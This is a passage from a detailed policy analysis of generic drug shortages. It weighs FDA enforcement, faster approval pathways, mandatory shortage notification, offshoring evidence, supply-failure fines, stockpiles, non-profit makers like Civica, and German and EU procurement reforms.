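New capacity usually comes too late to relieve a shortage, because a new plant generally takes two to three years to get FDA approval. Even Johnson & Johnson, which owned the Doxil brand, had to ask American and European regulators to approve a new, shared way of making it (RAPS (2012)). But regulators have some control over approvals. Lipodox reached patients within months once the FDA decided to allow it, because Sun already had a working factory that the agency had inspected.

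A shortage continues after a plant restarts. Hospitals and distributors have used up their stock by then, so the first batches fill old orders (Pharmaceutical Commerce, *FAQ*, 2026).

Buyers could reduce the risk by spreading their orders, but they would need to know which plants were in trouble. The FDA published its findings on Intas in January 2023, about two months after the inspection, and announced the cisplatin shortage at around the same time. It told MDedge that it does not list a drug until it has confirmed a shortage. That rule is sensible for an official list, but hospitals that relied on Intas had no public warning during those two months.

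### Whether enforcement caused the shutdowns

In June 2012 the Republican majority on a House committee blamed the FDA for the shortage crisis. Its report found that FDA enforcement had shut 30% of capacity at four of the largest makers of generic injectables, and that at least 128 of the 219 drugs then in shortage came from plants undergoing repairs after FDA action (House Oversight Committee's *Oversight Report* (2012)). The four were Teva, Hospira, Sandoz and Ben Venue's Bedford business (Pharmacy Times' *FDA Policies Source of Drug Shortages, House Committee Reports* (2012)).

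Lee largely agrees. She thinks the FDA, alarmed by the heparin deaths, demanded general upgrades when targeted repairs would have been enough. She also doubts that companies stopped voluntarily, since the FDA had threatened in warning letters to seize their drugs.

The FDA replied that the manufacturers had decided to stop, that its standards had not changed, and that inspectors had found glass, metal and bacterial toxins in the four firms' plants or products. The committee conceded that many of the plants were old and that some upgrades were desirable (Drug Topics).

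The committee's evidence is weaker than it looks. Four firms of that size make many injectables, so the 58% figure means little without the same figure for drugs that were not in shortage. The committee cited a jump in warning letters, but the FDA said most of the 2011 letters came from its new tobacco office. GAO found that active shortages had been rising since 2007, two years before the commissioner the committee blamed took office. The committee found no reports of patients harmed by drugs from the closed lines, but this is only mildly reassuring because such harm is hard to trace to a drug.

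The committee's better argument is that, even if every repair was justified, four big makers were carrying them out at once. Extra suppliers don't help when the same cause disrupts them all. The FDA may also have been too strict with Sandoz's plant in Quebec. The Canadian regulator inspected it soon after the FDA's warning and, by Lee's account, found no problems, yet Sandoz cut production. If the Canadian regulator was right, the FDA's stricter reading of the rules removed usable drugs from the market.

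None of the five cases above shows a rule closing a sound plant. The plants in Ohio, Michigan and Ahmedabad had quality problems before enforcement began. Rules played no part in Baxter's shutdown and only a small part in Pfizer's recall. This fits the federal task force's finding that 62% of shortages followed a manufacturing or quality problem. These cases are therefore much stronger evidence that concentrated supply is fragile than that safety rules cause concentration.

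### What ten companies told Pew

A company can stop making a drug without closing a plant, and then there may be no inspection record to consult. In 2017 the Pew Charitable Trusts, an American research and policy organisation, and a society of pharmaceutical engineers published interviews with more than 50 executives at ten companies about 29 products that had been in shortage. The executives said that makers leave a market because of quality problems, because a newer drug has replaced the old one, or because they want to concentrate on other products, often ones with better margins.

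Executives described regulation mainly as an obstacle to expansion. They said that getting approval for more capacity or a new machine takes so long and costs so much that they sometimes made no changes, especially for products developed 10 to 20 years earlier. If this is right, the approval rules may help explain why plants have the worn-out equipment that inspectors later object to.

The companies also wanted guaranteed sales before they would invest in preventing shortages, partly because they could not tell how long a competitor would be out of the market. A firm that spends a year preparing to replace a rival may find that the rival has resumed production and the price has returned to its earlier level.

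These interviews are useful for identifying possible causes of shortages but not for measuring their effects. Pew did not aim for a representative sample, and executives have an interest in blaming regulators and buyers for shortages of their own products. Other biases would understate the role of regulation. All ten companies were still in business, so the study excluded any firm that compliance costs had ruined. The House committee also reported that manufacturers were reluctant to publicly criticise the agency that inspects them.

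Companies' answers also depend on who is asking, and few would tell a government auditor that they skimp on maintenance. When GAO asked manufacturers whether price competition weakens the incentive to maintain plants, five of the six that responded said that manufacturers were still investing in them (340B Employed).

Inspection records are usually a better guide to why a plant closed than the company's stated reasons, but they do not always settle the question. Teva closed a plant in Irvine, California, after a string of FDA warning letters about contamination, dirty changing rooms and years of inadequate sterilisation. It had already recalled more than 2.5 million vials (CIDRAP's *US plant closure portends drug shortages, some critical*). Teva could truthfully have attributed the closure to quality problems, regulatory problems or a business decision.

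## Remedies that make entry easier

The executives Pew interviewed described regulation mainly as an obstacle to expansion. A regulator can address that complaint without accepting dirtier plants by reviewing applications sooner, accepting cheaper proof that the same standards are met, or rewarding the first firm to enter a neglected market. The 2017 fee redesign made contract plants cheaper to keep, and the FDA and Congress have tried several other measures since 2011. None of these measures can compel companies to act, and Thakur (2024), presenting for the FDA's shortage staff, pointed out that the agency cannot require a company to make a drug or to make more of it.

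### Faster and cheaper review

Priority review moves an application up the queue without changing what the applicant has to prove. President Obama ordered the FDA in October 2011 to speed up reviews that could ease a shortage. A 2017 law required priority for generics of drugs on the shortage list, and a 2020 law extended the requirement to inspections. In 2025 the agency expedited about 220 reviews, 164 of them for generics, and 10 inspections, according to the FDA's *Drug Shortages CY 2025*.

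A new generic application also gets priority if no more than three versions of the drug have approval and no patent blocks it (Larson 2026, *Prioritizing Original and Supplemental ANDAs*). The count includes approved products that nobody sells any more. A drug with one active maker and three dormant approvals therefore does not qualify on this ground, even though hospitals can buy it from only one firm.

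The rules are less favorable to back-up plants. A company that already sells a drug must file a supplement to its approval to make it at a second factory. Supplements can get priority in a shortage, a public health emergency, or a few other special cases, but not because the drug has few makers. A sole maker that wants a second plant before a shortage or emergency has to wait its turn. Very few generic injectables have a second factory, so this seems like a poor place to save reviewers' time.

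There is little evidence on how well priority review works. GAO found that it may have helped reduce new shortages in the years after the 2011 peak but that ongoing shortages had not improved, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA's Priority Reviews May Have Helped Reduce New Drug Shortages*. New shortages fell for several reasons, so it is hard to say more than that priority review may have helped. The lack of progress on ongoing shortages is not very surprising, because a firm with a quick approval still needs an available production line.

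Another option is to cut the cost of the application. In May 2026 the FDA revised its advice on generic inhalers to reduce the expensive clinical studies that makers have to run, according to *Ensuring Quality and Access* (2026). This lowers the fixed cost of entry and could matter a lot for complicated products. It helps less with old injectables, because makers of simple injected solutions can often already get a waiver from bioequivalence testing.

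### Competitive generic therapies

In 2017 Congress created a reward for entering neglected markets. The FDA can designate a generic as a competitive generic therapy if no more than one version of the drug, brand or generic, is on the market. The agency may then speed up the generic's development and review. The first firm to win approval can get 180 days in which the FDA approves no further copies, though firms already selling the drug can keep selling it.

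The firm loses the reward if it doesn't launch within 75 days of approval, and the 180 days start only at launch, so the FDA can keep approving rivals until then. An older reward, exclusivity for the first generic maker to challenge a brand's patents, shows why these conditions matter. Chahal, Patel and Shimer (2021), in *Marketing of First Generic Drugs Approved by U.S. FDA*, found that only half of the 204 first generics with that exclusivity were on sale six months after approval. Some brand and generic companies had settled their patent disputes on terms that delayed the launch, which could also keep other generics off the market.

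Generic makers see the second condition differently. Law360 (2024) calls it a loophole that hurts the business case for the pathway, because a rival may win approval just before the first firm launches. Apotex, a Canadian company, won the first approval under the pathway in August 2018, for a potassium chloride solution. It soon had trouble with its exclusivity because of timing, according to GaBI Online's *Apotex having trouble with Competitive Generic Therapy exclusivity*. Patients benefit if a second rival enters the market, but a firm deciding whether to enter cannot count on exclusivity.

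*US Food and Drug Administration Competitive Generic Therapy Approvals and Drug Competition* (Kho, Patel and Chahal, 2025) followed the 127 products that the FDA approved with a chance of exclusivity between October 2017 and the end of 2022. The price column covers the 94 launched products with usable sales data and compares prices in the year after launch with those in the year before.

| Type of product | Approved | Launched within 75 days | Median price change |
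|---|---|---|---|
| Injectables | 34 | 23 (68%) | −7% |
| Pills | 57 | 50 (88%) | −24% |
| Liquids taken by mouth | 17 | 14 (82%) | −18% |
| Eye and nose products | 8 | 8 (100%) | −13% |
| Skin products | 11 | 11 (100%) | −29% |
| All | 127 | 106 (83%) | −18% |

Kho and colleagues, who work at the FDA, compare the 83% with the 50% for patent challengers and credit the 75-day deadline for the difference. But patent settlements explain many of the challengers' slow launches. In Chahal and colleagues' data, about 72% of the first generics that did not challenge a patent were on sale within six months. That figure may be too low, because their prescription records left out hospitals. The deadline probably helps, but by much less than Kho and colleagues' comparison suggests.

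A year after launch, the newcomers had 31% of the volume and charged 40% less than the old average price, while the incumbents had cut their prices by 16%. The reward of 180 days' exclusivity held back some competitors, since the number of other generics in these markets rose from 13 to 22 around the time it ran out. But Pink Sheet's *Generic Drugs* found that exclusivity kept rivals out for only a small share of the products.

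Kho and colleagues could not tell whether the pathway attracted firms or rewarded those that would have entered anyway. They measured prices and volumes but not shortages, so the pathway's effect on the reliability of supply is unknown.

### Imports and flexibility during a shortage

When a drug is in short supply, the FDA can allow imports of a foreign version it hasn't approved, or let a maker keep selling a product with a known defect under extra safeguards. It used this discretion 78 times in 2025, for 67 products. In some cases it had makers supply a filter with the drug to catch particles, test batches more thoroughly, or accept an outside overseer in the factory. Recent imports listed by the FDA include physostigmine, an antidote, in 2023 and the malaria drug tafenoquine in 2025.

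The cisplatin shortage shows both the value and the limits of making entry easier. In its 2025 review of shortage policy, GAO reported that the FDA worked with the five existing makers to raise output, helped a sixth to resume production and let a seventh import the drug temporarily. The shortage still lasted until June 2024, about 19 months after inspectors visited the Intas plant. Doctors had switched to carboplatin, but makers other than Intas could not keep up with demand for that drug either. Two more firms started selling carboplatin, but it was still in short supply in December 2024.

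Sometimes the obstacle is a government limit on production. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets quotas for how much of certain controlled substances each company may make. In July 2024 the FDA asked the DEA to raise the quota for lisdexamfetamine, a scarce drug for attention disorders, and the DEA did so that September. If makers have unused capacity, raising a quota adds supply without requiring a new plant.

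Imports depend on a foreign maker having stock to spare, and a temporary permit gives that maker little reason to build capacity for American patients. Sun's copy of Doxil was a fortunate exception, because Sun later won full approval. Relaxing the rules often also worsens the too-important-to-fail problem.

### Relying on other regulators' inspections

A plant that sells in several countries may face several sets of inspectors checking much the same things. Under an agreement with the European Union that took effect in 2017, the FDA can use European inspectors' reports on European plants instead of sending its own staff, and European regulators can use FDA reports on American plants. By July 2019 the FDA had accepted the inspectorates of all the member states. The agreement saves plants time on duplicate inspections without changing the standard they must meet.

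Geography limits what the agreement can do for generics. According to FDA (2025), 44% of the makers of active ingredients are in India, 22% are in China and 9% are in the United States, so at most about a quarter are in Europe. The agreement can still help indirectly if the FDA sends the inspectors it frees up to India and China. But a new supplier still needs approval for each drug, which costs far more than hosting an inspection.

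Reliance also means choosing whose judgement counts when regulators disagree, as the Canadian and American ones reportedly did over Sandoz's Quebec plant.

### The duty to warn

A regulator can speed up a review or find an importer only if it knows that a shortage may be coming. The 2012 law that created the generic fees also broadened the duty to warn the FDA. Makers of most drugs for serious conditions must report a permanent discontinuation or an interruption likely to disrupt supply. A company that plans to stop making such a drug must give six months' notice, according to *Proposal for Handling of Medicine Shortages*. The 2020 law extended the duty to interruptions in the supply of active ingredients. It also required makers to keep a plan for supply risks at each plant and to report yearly how much of each drug they produce. These duties add very little to a supplier's fixed costs compared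 with a sterile production line.

In 2025 the FDA received 1,424 warnings from 167 companies. It says it prevented 330 shortages that year, and it counted only four new ones, compared with 251 in 2011. GAO explains that the FDA counts a shortage as prevented if a company reports a disruption and the drug does not run short, due in part to the agency's response. Nobody knows how many of those disruptions would have passed without harm. Warnings also outnumbered prevented and new shortages combined by over a thousand. Several warnings can concern one drug, but many must still have been about minor problems.

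Pharmacists saw a smaller improvement, with 89 new shortages in 2025 by ASHP's broader definition. The average length of the remaining shortages rose from about two years in 2019 to 5.3 years in 2025, according to RAPS's *USP drug shortages declined in 2025 but are lasting longer*. The average rose partly because fewer new shortages joined the list, but warnings have not ended the older ones.

*Alleviating Drug Shortages* offers better evidence because it uses rule changes in two countries at different times. According to Notre Dame News' *Operational transparency mandates help reduce drug shortages, research finds*, the researchers compared American shortages from 2010 to 2015 and Canadian ones from 2017 to 2019, measuring how long each drug took to recover and how many days a year it was short. They concluded that mandatory reporting helps reduce shortages. American shortages peaked in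 2011 and might have fallen anyway as new plants opened, but the Canadian results strengthen the case because Canada did not adopt the rest of the American law.

Mandatory notice has a worse record elsewhere. *State of the European Union's early notification obligation for drug shortages* examined eight European countries between 2020 and 2022. Companies gave the required 60 days' notice for only 3.9% of shortages caused by production problems, and for 74.3% they gave notice on the day the shortage began or later. Finland did best, with 10% of all its shortages reported on time, and notice improved there when it charged companies fees that rose with lateness. In Israel, reported shortages rose every year from 2013 to 2018 despite mandatory notice, though better reporting could explain part of that rise (Vishkautzan, Marom and Gorelik, 2019, in *Abstracts from the 7th International Jerusalem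 Conference on Health Policy*).

The American duty has weak penalties too. When a company fails to give notice, the FDA sends it a public letter, but it has sent only 11 since 2014 and none in 2024 or 2025. Companies may be complying, as the agency believes. They may also benefit from reporting, which can bring faster reviews and some leniency.

The biggest gap in the reporting rules is that makers do not have to report a surge in demand unless it interrupts their production. GAO found that rising demand contributed to 65% of the shortages listed in July 2024, up from 49% at the end of 2019. Before one cancer drug ran short in 2018, two of its makers saw demand rise but did not tell the FDA. The agency says that if it had known, it could have asked all the makers to adjust. That shortage lasted 17 months. The FDA has asked Congress for the power to require reports of demand surges.

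### New American plants and faster review for US-made drugs

In May 2025 President Trump ordered regulatory relief for companies that make medicines in the United States. The FDA's main response is PreCheck, a pilot programme that began taking applications in February 2026. In the first phase, FDA staff review a new plant's design and documents before it starts operating. In the second, the company meets the agency before filing a drug application so that inspections can start earlier. The aim is to catch design flaws, such as a bad air system, while they are still cheap to fix.

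PreCheck does not replace the inspection tied to a particular drug, as PharmaSource's *FDA Opens PreCheck Program for Domestic Manufacturing* notes. It also favours companies with manufacturing experience, according to FDA Law Blog's *Who Qualifies for the New FDA PreCheck Pilot Program?*. This preference makes sense if the goal is to get plants running, but it helps newcomers less.

More than 80 companies asked to join, and in June 2026 the FDA chose seven. Two will make cell or gene therapies, Eli Lilly will make ingredients for its own medicines, and Regeneron, Kyowa Kirin and Fujifilm will work on biotechnology products. Only Amneal's plant on Long Island, which will make sterile liquids for pain, lung and eye conditions, looks likely to produce the kind of drug that usually runs short. *Amneal's Planned Sterile Facility Creates Opportunity For Aseptic Filling* (Pharmaceutical Online,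 2026) describes the plant as still planned. The programme is therefore too new to have affected supply, and its first effects will probably be on expensive medicines.

Since October 2025 an FDA pilot has also offered priority review for generics made in the United States. Both the finished drug and its active ingredient must be made there, and any bioequivalence testing must be done there. Only 9% of ingredient makers are in the United States, so most generics cannot qualify. Larson adds that meeting several grounds for priority brings no extra benefit, so the pilot does nothing for an American-made copy of a drug with few makers, which would have had priority anyway. The FDA's mid-2026 summary of its domestic manufacturing measures describes the pilot's aims but lists no approvals under it.

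Programmes like these can also end before a plant opens. The FDA's national priority vouchers promised very fast reviews for selected drugs, and domestic manufacturing was one way to qualify. Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency had quietly shelved the vouchers by November 2026. A company that needs years to build a factory can reasonably give less weight to a benefit that may not last that long.

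### Whether entry pays

The main objection to all these measures is that a new maker gains little from quick entry if the price will not cover its fixed cost. The figures support this for small markets. In the 2016 sales records, half of all makers sold less than $800,000 of a given generic a year. If production takes 42% of sales, as Holtkamp and Murphy assumed, a maker selling $800,000 a year keeps $464,000. It would need nearly 13 years to recover $5.9 million, their lowest estimate of the cost of launching an injectable. Even if six months of exclusivity doubled the firm's earnings, it would add only about $230,000, or 4% of that cost. Entering a year sooner would help a little, but the firm would still need nearly 13 years of sales to recover the cost.

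If the objection is right, some firms will win approval and then not launch. These firms have already spent most of the development money, so they hold back either because they expect too little profit on each sale or because they have a better use for the production line. Of the 687 first generics that Chahal and colleagues studied, 118 had not launched by November 2019, at least 28 months after approval. But patent settlements explain some of those cases, and others may have been hospital drugs that launched but did not appear in the prescription records.

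Competitive generic therapies are a cleaner test because their exclusivity is reserved for drugs that have no live patents when the firm applies. A third of the approved injectables missed the 75-day deadline, compared with 11% of the other products, so the objection seems strongest for the type of drug that runs short most often. The missed deadlines don't prove that price was the reason, since injectables are also harder to make. Some of these firms may also have launched after the deadline.

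Two thirds of the injectables did launch in time, though, so firms clearly expect entry to be profitable in some thin markets. Both datasets also cover only approved drugs. They leave out markets so unprofitable that no firm applies for approval, so launch rates understate the problem.

Makers that enter a market may not stay in it. Kho and colleagues followed sales for only a year and say that it will take longer to see whether some of these markets can support several makers. The FDA approved 689 generic applications in fiscal 2025, yet CIDRAP reports that discontinuations in 2025 were at their highest level since 2019. *Chinese whispers* recounts the federal task force's findings that prices rarely rose once a drug ran short, and that many makers had stopped production before the shortage for commercial reasons. In markets like those, faster approval will bring in few suppliers unless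 buyers also pay more.

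## Remedies that pay for reliable supply

Faster approval does little for a maker that cannot earn back its costs, so another group of remedies changes what buyers pay for. To test these remedies, researchers need to know which factory makes which drug, but hospitals and sometimes the FDA don't have this information. Galdin (2024), in *Resilience of Global Supply Chains and Generic Drug Shortages*, identified the factories for 1,220 sterile injectables sold in the United States between 2004 and 2019. She combined the University of Utah's shortage histories with a confidential FDA list of plants and with customs records, searching the shipment descriptions for drug names.

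### Whether moving production abroad caused shortages

In the early 2000s about 15% of the plants making generics for the American market were abroad, and by 2020 more than 80% were. Galdin finds that drugs whose production moved to Asia were 56% more likely to run short than American-made ones, and that their shortages lasted 130 days longer on average.

She reached this result in two ways. In the simpler one, she matched each drug that moved abroad with similar drugs that stayed, using their price, age, medical use and number of makers, and compared how often the two groups ran short before and after the move. Matching accounts for differences she could observe, but makers may also have moved the drugs they expected to have trouble with.

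Her other method used a cause of offshoring that should be unrelated to a drug's problems in America. Makers tend to build plants near large markets. As Asian populations aged and gained health insurance, demand there grew faster for some drugs than for others, depending on the diseases they treat. Galdin predicted this growth from each country's age structure and from disease rates elsewhere. She then checked whether drugs with faster predicted demand growth in Asia ran short more often in the United States.

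| Method | Chance of a shortage | Length of shortages |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regression, all plants in Asia compared with none | 6 percentage points higher | |
| Matched comparison | 12–13% higher | 125 days longer |
| Predicted demand, all plants abroad compared with none | 31 percentage points higher | |
| Predicted demand, all plants in Asia compared with none | 54 percentage points higher | 130 days longer |

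The headline figure comes from the method in the last row and is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 1 percentage point to more than 100. The method also assumes that growing Asian demand affects American supply only by moving plants. But a plant in India with more customers at home might have less to send to America, which would make offshoring look worse than it is. The matched comparison is probably more reliable, and it still points to more and longer shortages.

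Galdin's explanation is relevant to the claim that safety rules reduce the number of suppliers. The FDA inspected domestic plants about every 2.5 years and plants in Asia about every 14 years, although the same standards applied to both. A maker could therefore move to Asia and spend less on reliability than American inspectors would tolerate. On this account, strict enforcement at home moved production to places with weaker enforcement, where supply failed more often. But Asian plants were also cheaper to run for other reasons, and a tax break for production in US territories ended in 2006, around the time the move abroad began.

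She also controlled for the number of companies making each drug. Each additional maker was associated with a 1 to 2 percentage point higher chance of a new shortage, even after she allowed for price, patent status and lasting differences between drugs. This matches the earlier arithmetic on supplier numbers, but her data do not record how many vials were missing, so she could not test whether the shortages with more makers were also milder.

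### Why fines might work better than higher prices

Galdin also estimated how buyers choose between makers. A higher price clearly reduced a maker's sales, but a better supply record, measured as the share of the past year in which the maker was not in shortage, had an effect indistinguishable from zero. Buyers may not know the record, or they may not care about it because the law treats approved copies as interchangeable. She found both explanations possible and leaned towards the first.

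She then built a model of the market and simulated three policies. In the model, makers choose a location, bid a price and decide how much to produce before they know whether their production will fail. They can insure against failure by making more than they have contracted to sell or by choosing a safer location.

| Simulated policy | Consumer welfare | Price | Demand that goes unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
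| Fines for failing to supply | up 30–37% | up 5–15% | down about 45% at a moderate fine |
| Prices that rise in a shortage | up 2–9% | contract price slightly lower | down overall, but up for plants in the US and other rich countries |
| Subsidy of 10% of revenue for moving production to the US | up 1–2% | up about 30% | up 10–12% |

A fine for missing vials can cover the cost of making extra ones as insurance. In a made-up example, a vial sells for $3 and costs $2 to make, and the maker has a one-in-five chance of falling short. An extra vial brings in $3 one time in five, or 60 cents on average, so making it loses money. If the buyer charges a $7 fine for each missing vial, the extra vial earns or saves $10 one time in five, or $2 on average, which just covers its cost.

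Fines also let buyers favour reliable makers without inspecting their factories. Suppose a failure wipes out a year of a maker's deliveries. A maker with a 20% chance of failure would expect to pay $1.40 in fines per contracted vial, and one with a 5% chance would expect to pay 35 cents. The reliable maker could spend up to $1.05 more per vial on maintenance and still match its rival's bid.

Letting prices rise during a shortage also rewards makers for having spare vials, but it pays them more when supply fails, even if they could have prevented the failure. In the simulation, shortages became more frequent but less severe, because makers in Asia, who expected large losses of output, produced more as insurance. Makers in the United States and other rich countries, who expected small losses, held back supply to get the higher price. Production also moved further abroad.

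The subsidy did badly because production costs more in the United States, so makers there keep smaller buffers. Breakdowns became 5 to 7% less likely, but when one happened, more patients went without the drug. A 20% subsidy raised prices by about half and left unmet demand slightly higher than before.

All three policies raised market concentration while fewer patients went without the drugs they needed, so a higher HHI doesn't necessarily mean that a market serves patients worse. A fine shifts sales from makers that often fail to supply to makers that rarely do, which can make the market both more concentrated and more reliable. Galdin also cites a study of Chile by Atal, Cuesta and Sæthre (2022), which found that stricter quality rules for generics raised concentration and prices. Some low-quality makers left, some high-quality ones entered, and demand for generics grew because buyers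 trusted them more. This is better evidence than anything in the American record that a quality rule can concentrate a drug market, and it suggests that patients may still benefit.

The simulated gains depend heavily on the model's assumptions, though:

- The set of approved makers is fixed. Concentration can rise because sales shift between makers, but the model cannot show whether fines would drive small makers out or deter new ones.
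- A maker can always produce more at the same cost per vial. Real injectable plants often run close to full capacity, so a fine might not bring forth the extra vials.
- A maker can't make a plant more reliable by maintaining it better. This probably understates the benefit of fines, since better maintenance is much of what they are meant to buy.
- Vials left over are thrown away, and nobody carries stock from one quarter to the next.

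The estimated breakdowns also look too large to take literally, since they imply that a typical quarterly shock leaves an American plant with about 41% of its planned output and an Asian plant with about 24%. The ranking of the policies is therefore more believable than the 30 to 37% figure.

Small makers are the biggest worry. In the example, a maker that contracts for 100,000 vials would take in $300,000 and owe $700,000 if its plant failed for a year. Many would refuse to bid on those terms unless the price rose. Contracts between purchasing groups and makers already contain failure-to-supply clauses that penalize makers for not delivering, but Galdin reports that buyers seldom enforce them. The head of the purchasing groups' association told her that the groups prefer to work with a struggling maker and treat other suppliers as a last resort. That preference makes sense for a buyer with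 no other source, but it also gives the maker less reason to prevent supply failures.

### Evidence from real prices

Evidence from actual price differences is less dramatic but depends less on a model. In 2022 the purchasing group Premier had more than 400 drugs under contract at $3 a vial or less, and 42% of them were in shortage, compared with 6% of drugs above $10 (quoted in Galdin). Cheap drugs differ from expensive ones in many other ways, so the comparison shows where shortages occur but not how raising a price would affect them.

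In *Regulated Prices, Global Capacity, and Drug Shortages*, Dubois, Majewska and Reig (2026) studied France, where the state regulates drug prices. They found that higher French prices made shortages both less likely and smaller, while higher British prices made French shortages less likely but larger. They argue that a higher price in any country gives manufacturers a reason to build more capacity, but when supply fails, the drug goes to the country that pays more. In their simulations for antipsychotic drugs, raising selected prices cut shortages substantially at limited cost.

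Together with the study of Medicare's payment cut, this is decent evidence that low prices contribute to shortages. Neither study shows whether higher prices brought in more makers. Part of the benefit a country gets from paying more may come from outbidding its neighbours, and that part would disappear if they all raised prices at once.

### Ratings of plant quality

The FDA has tried to make reliability visible through its Quality Management Maturity programme. A maturity assessment looks at how far a plant goes beyond the minimum rules, in five areas:

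1. management's commitment to quality
2. planning for disruptions
3. the quality system itself
4. technical skill
5. how far staff take part in finding and fixing problems

The FDA ran two small pilots in the early 2020s, one with American plants that make finished drugs and one with foreign ingredient plants. In both 2024 and 2025, it invited up to nine volunteers to help test its assessment method. Hospitals do not see the results. Industry groups have objected that a rating would add work without promising a better price. No evaluation has shown that plants with higher scores have fewer shortages.

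Ratings would help if hospitals ignore reliability because they cannot see it, but would do little if hospitals ignore it because others bear most of the harm. Buyers do seem to want the information. According to Galdin, the purchasing group Vizient arranged in 2021 to get shortage histories and warnings from the University of Utah. Her estimate of how buyers choose uses data that end in 2019, so it cannot show whether the arrangement changed what hospitals bought.

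A rating could also concentrate supply. If large buyers began to insist on a good score, the assessment would act like another fixed compliance cost, though the FDA could reduce this effect by paying for the assessment.

Some legislators would rather label drugs with their country of origin, and a Senate committee held a hearing on the idea in January 2026. Colvill (2026), in *Testimony of Stephen Colvill*, told the committee that chronic shortages, doubts about quality and geopolitical risk overlap but need different solutions. A country label is also a poor guide to reliability; Ben Venue's failing plant, for example, was in Ohio.

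### Paying for stocks

A stockpile helps regardless of what caused the shortage, and it lasts longer when less of the supply is missing. If a country holds six months' supply and loses half its production, the stockpile covers the gap for a year, which is roughly how long Intas took to restart cisplatin production. If the only manufacturer stops, the same stockpile lasts six months. Stockpiles and second suppliers therefore make each other more useful.

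In October 2024, Medicare began paying independent hospitals with 100 beds or fewer for its share of the cost of keeping a six-month supply of essential medicines, but not for the drugs themselves. Medicare put the cost at about $0.3 million a year for roughly 500 eligible hospitals, or about $600 each. Wosińska and Frank estimated that shortages cost an average hospital around $100,000 a year. A payment this small is unlikely to change what many hospitals do, and Medicare has not published an evaluation.

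Medicare had a reason to start small. If every hospital built up six months' stock of a drug within a year, orders for it would rise by half that year, and plants with no spare capacity could not fill the extra orders. Spreading the purchases over five years would cut the yearly increase to 10%. For similar reasons, hospitals cannot use the payment to start stocking a drug that is already in shortage.

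In April 2024 the US health department proposed a much larger program, estimated to cost roughly $3 billion to $5 billion over ten years. Medicare would reward hospitals for buying in ways that support reliable supply, such as keeping reserve stocks and signing longer contracts with dependable manufacturers. This addresses the objection that ratings alone give hospitals no reason to pay more, but the plan needed legislation and has not been tested in a trial.

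Governments can also hold stocks or order companies to do so. The US set up a reserve of active pharmaceutical ingredients in 2020, and in August 2025 President Trump ordered officials to fill it with six months' supply of the ingredients for about 26 critical drugs. Ingredients are cheaper to store than finished vials and often keep longer. But manufacturers still have to turn them into sterile drugs, and the worst failures have usually happened at that stage. An ingredient reserve would not have helped with any of the five shutdowns described earlier.

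The reserve makes more sense as insurance against a foreign government cutting off supply. The Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, describes geopolitical trouble as a potential concern rather than a current cause of shortages. A reserve could therefore be worth having even if it did not reduce the number of shortages in an ordinary year.

Finland has the longest experience with compulsory stocks, which it has required since the 1980s. Makers and importers must hold three to ten months' normal use of listed medicines, and the state pays part of the cost of financing these stocks. A company that runs low can ask the medicines agency for permission to draw on its stock. Finnish companies still report many shortages every year, but these do not necessarily leave patients without medicine, since the stocks are meant to keep them supplied until deliveries resume. No study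 seems to have compared patients' access to medicines in Finland with access in a similar country without the rule.

Compulsory stocks also impose a heavier cost on some firms than others. A company that sells little in a small country may withdraw the product rather than store ten months' supply. If large countries order bigger stocks while supply is tight, smaller neighbours may find less to buy.

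### Non-profit makers and long contracts

Civica is a non-profit drug company that American hospital groups and charities founded in 2018. Its members have about a third of the country's hospital beds. They commit to buying part of what they need from Civica for several years, which gives the factories that supply Civica predictable sales. Every member pays the same price, and Civica aims to keep about six months' stock.

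The executives Pew interviewed had asked for guaranteed sales, which also lower the risk of entering a small market. If launching an injectable costs $5.9 million and production costs equal 42% of sales, a maker needs about $10 million in sales to break even. A five-year promise to buy $2 million worth a year would just cover that. Without the promise, a rival could take those sales by bidding a few cents less.

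Civica's first drugs came from existing makers such as Hikma and Xellia, so in some markets it put a new label on drugs from a plant that already supplied hospitals. It has since built its own sterile plant in Petersburg, Virginia, which could add capacity. Civica sells more than 80 drugs, and its growth shows that many hospitals will pay for steadier supply when someone organises it for them. But no independent study appears to have compared shortages at member hospitals with those at similar non-member hospitals. Even a clear difference would be hard to attribute to Civica, because large, well-run hospital groups were the most likely to join.

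California's CalRx programme, created by a 2020 law, puts a state label on low-priced medicines. It sells the overdose drug naloxone at $24 for two doses, and since January 2026 it has offered insulin pens for $11 each through Civica. The state set aside $100 million for its insulin effort. It chose these products to make medicine more affordable, not to prevent shortages. Amneal makes the naloxone and the Indian company Biocon makes the insulin. Both companies already made these products, so CalRx has not added a backup factory for either one. The label could still make supply more reliable if the state used it to guarantee a new manufacturer's sales.

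### Tenders with several winners

A buyer can also reduce its dependence on one supplier by splitting the order, but each extra maker adds its own fixed costs. If keeping a drug in production costs each maker $1 million a year, whatever the volume, a second maker adds five cents per vial for a drug that sells 20 million vials a year. For a drug that sells one million, it adds a dollar. Splitting orders therefore adds the most per vial to low-volume drugs, which most often depend on one maker.

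Germany's health insurers buy many generics through tenders, which reward the lowest price. Under a law that took effect in July 2023, insurers must divide their antibiotic tenders into lots and reserve half the lots for bidders whose active ingredient comes from Europe. The law also requires makers that win discount contracts to hold several months' stock. For many children's medicines, it abolished discount contracts and allowed makers to raise prices.

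The European half reportedly attracted no bids for several antibiotics in the first round, which is not surprising because few European plants still make these ingredients. A two-year contract also gives manufacturers little reason to build new plants. Germany has published no evaluation that separates the effect of the new tenders from other changes since the shortages of winter 2022.

The European Union is about to apply similar ideas more widely. Negotiators agreed on the Critical Medicines Act in May 2026, and the Parliament approved it in late November by 592 votes to 35, with 30 abstentions (The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026)). The act covers medicines such as antibiotics, insulin and vaccines. Public buyers of critical medicines will have to support diverse and reliable sources, and will face stricter duties where the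 EU depends heavily on one or a few outside countries (ESWI's *European Commission welcomes political agreement on Critical Medicines Act* (2026)).

The Act also supports "strategic projects" to build or modernise factories in the EU. Companies that take public money for these projects must give priority to supplying the EU. Groups of five or more countries can buy medicines together. Member states will share data on their stocks and can pass medicines to each other voluntarily, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. The firm expected the final text to appear in the EU's Official Journal towards the end of 2026. A wider reform of EU medicines law takes effect on 23 December 2026 (RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026)). The reform lets countries require companies to supply enough of a medicine to meet patients' needs.

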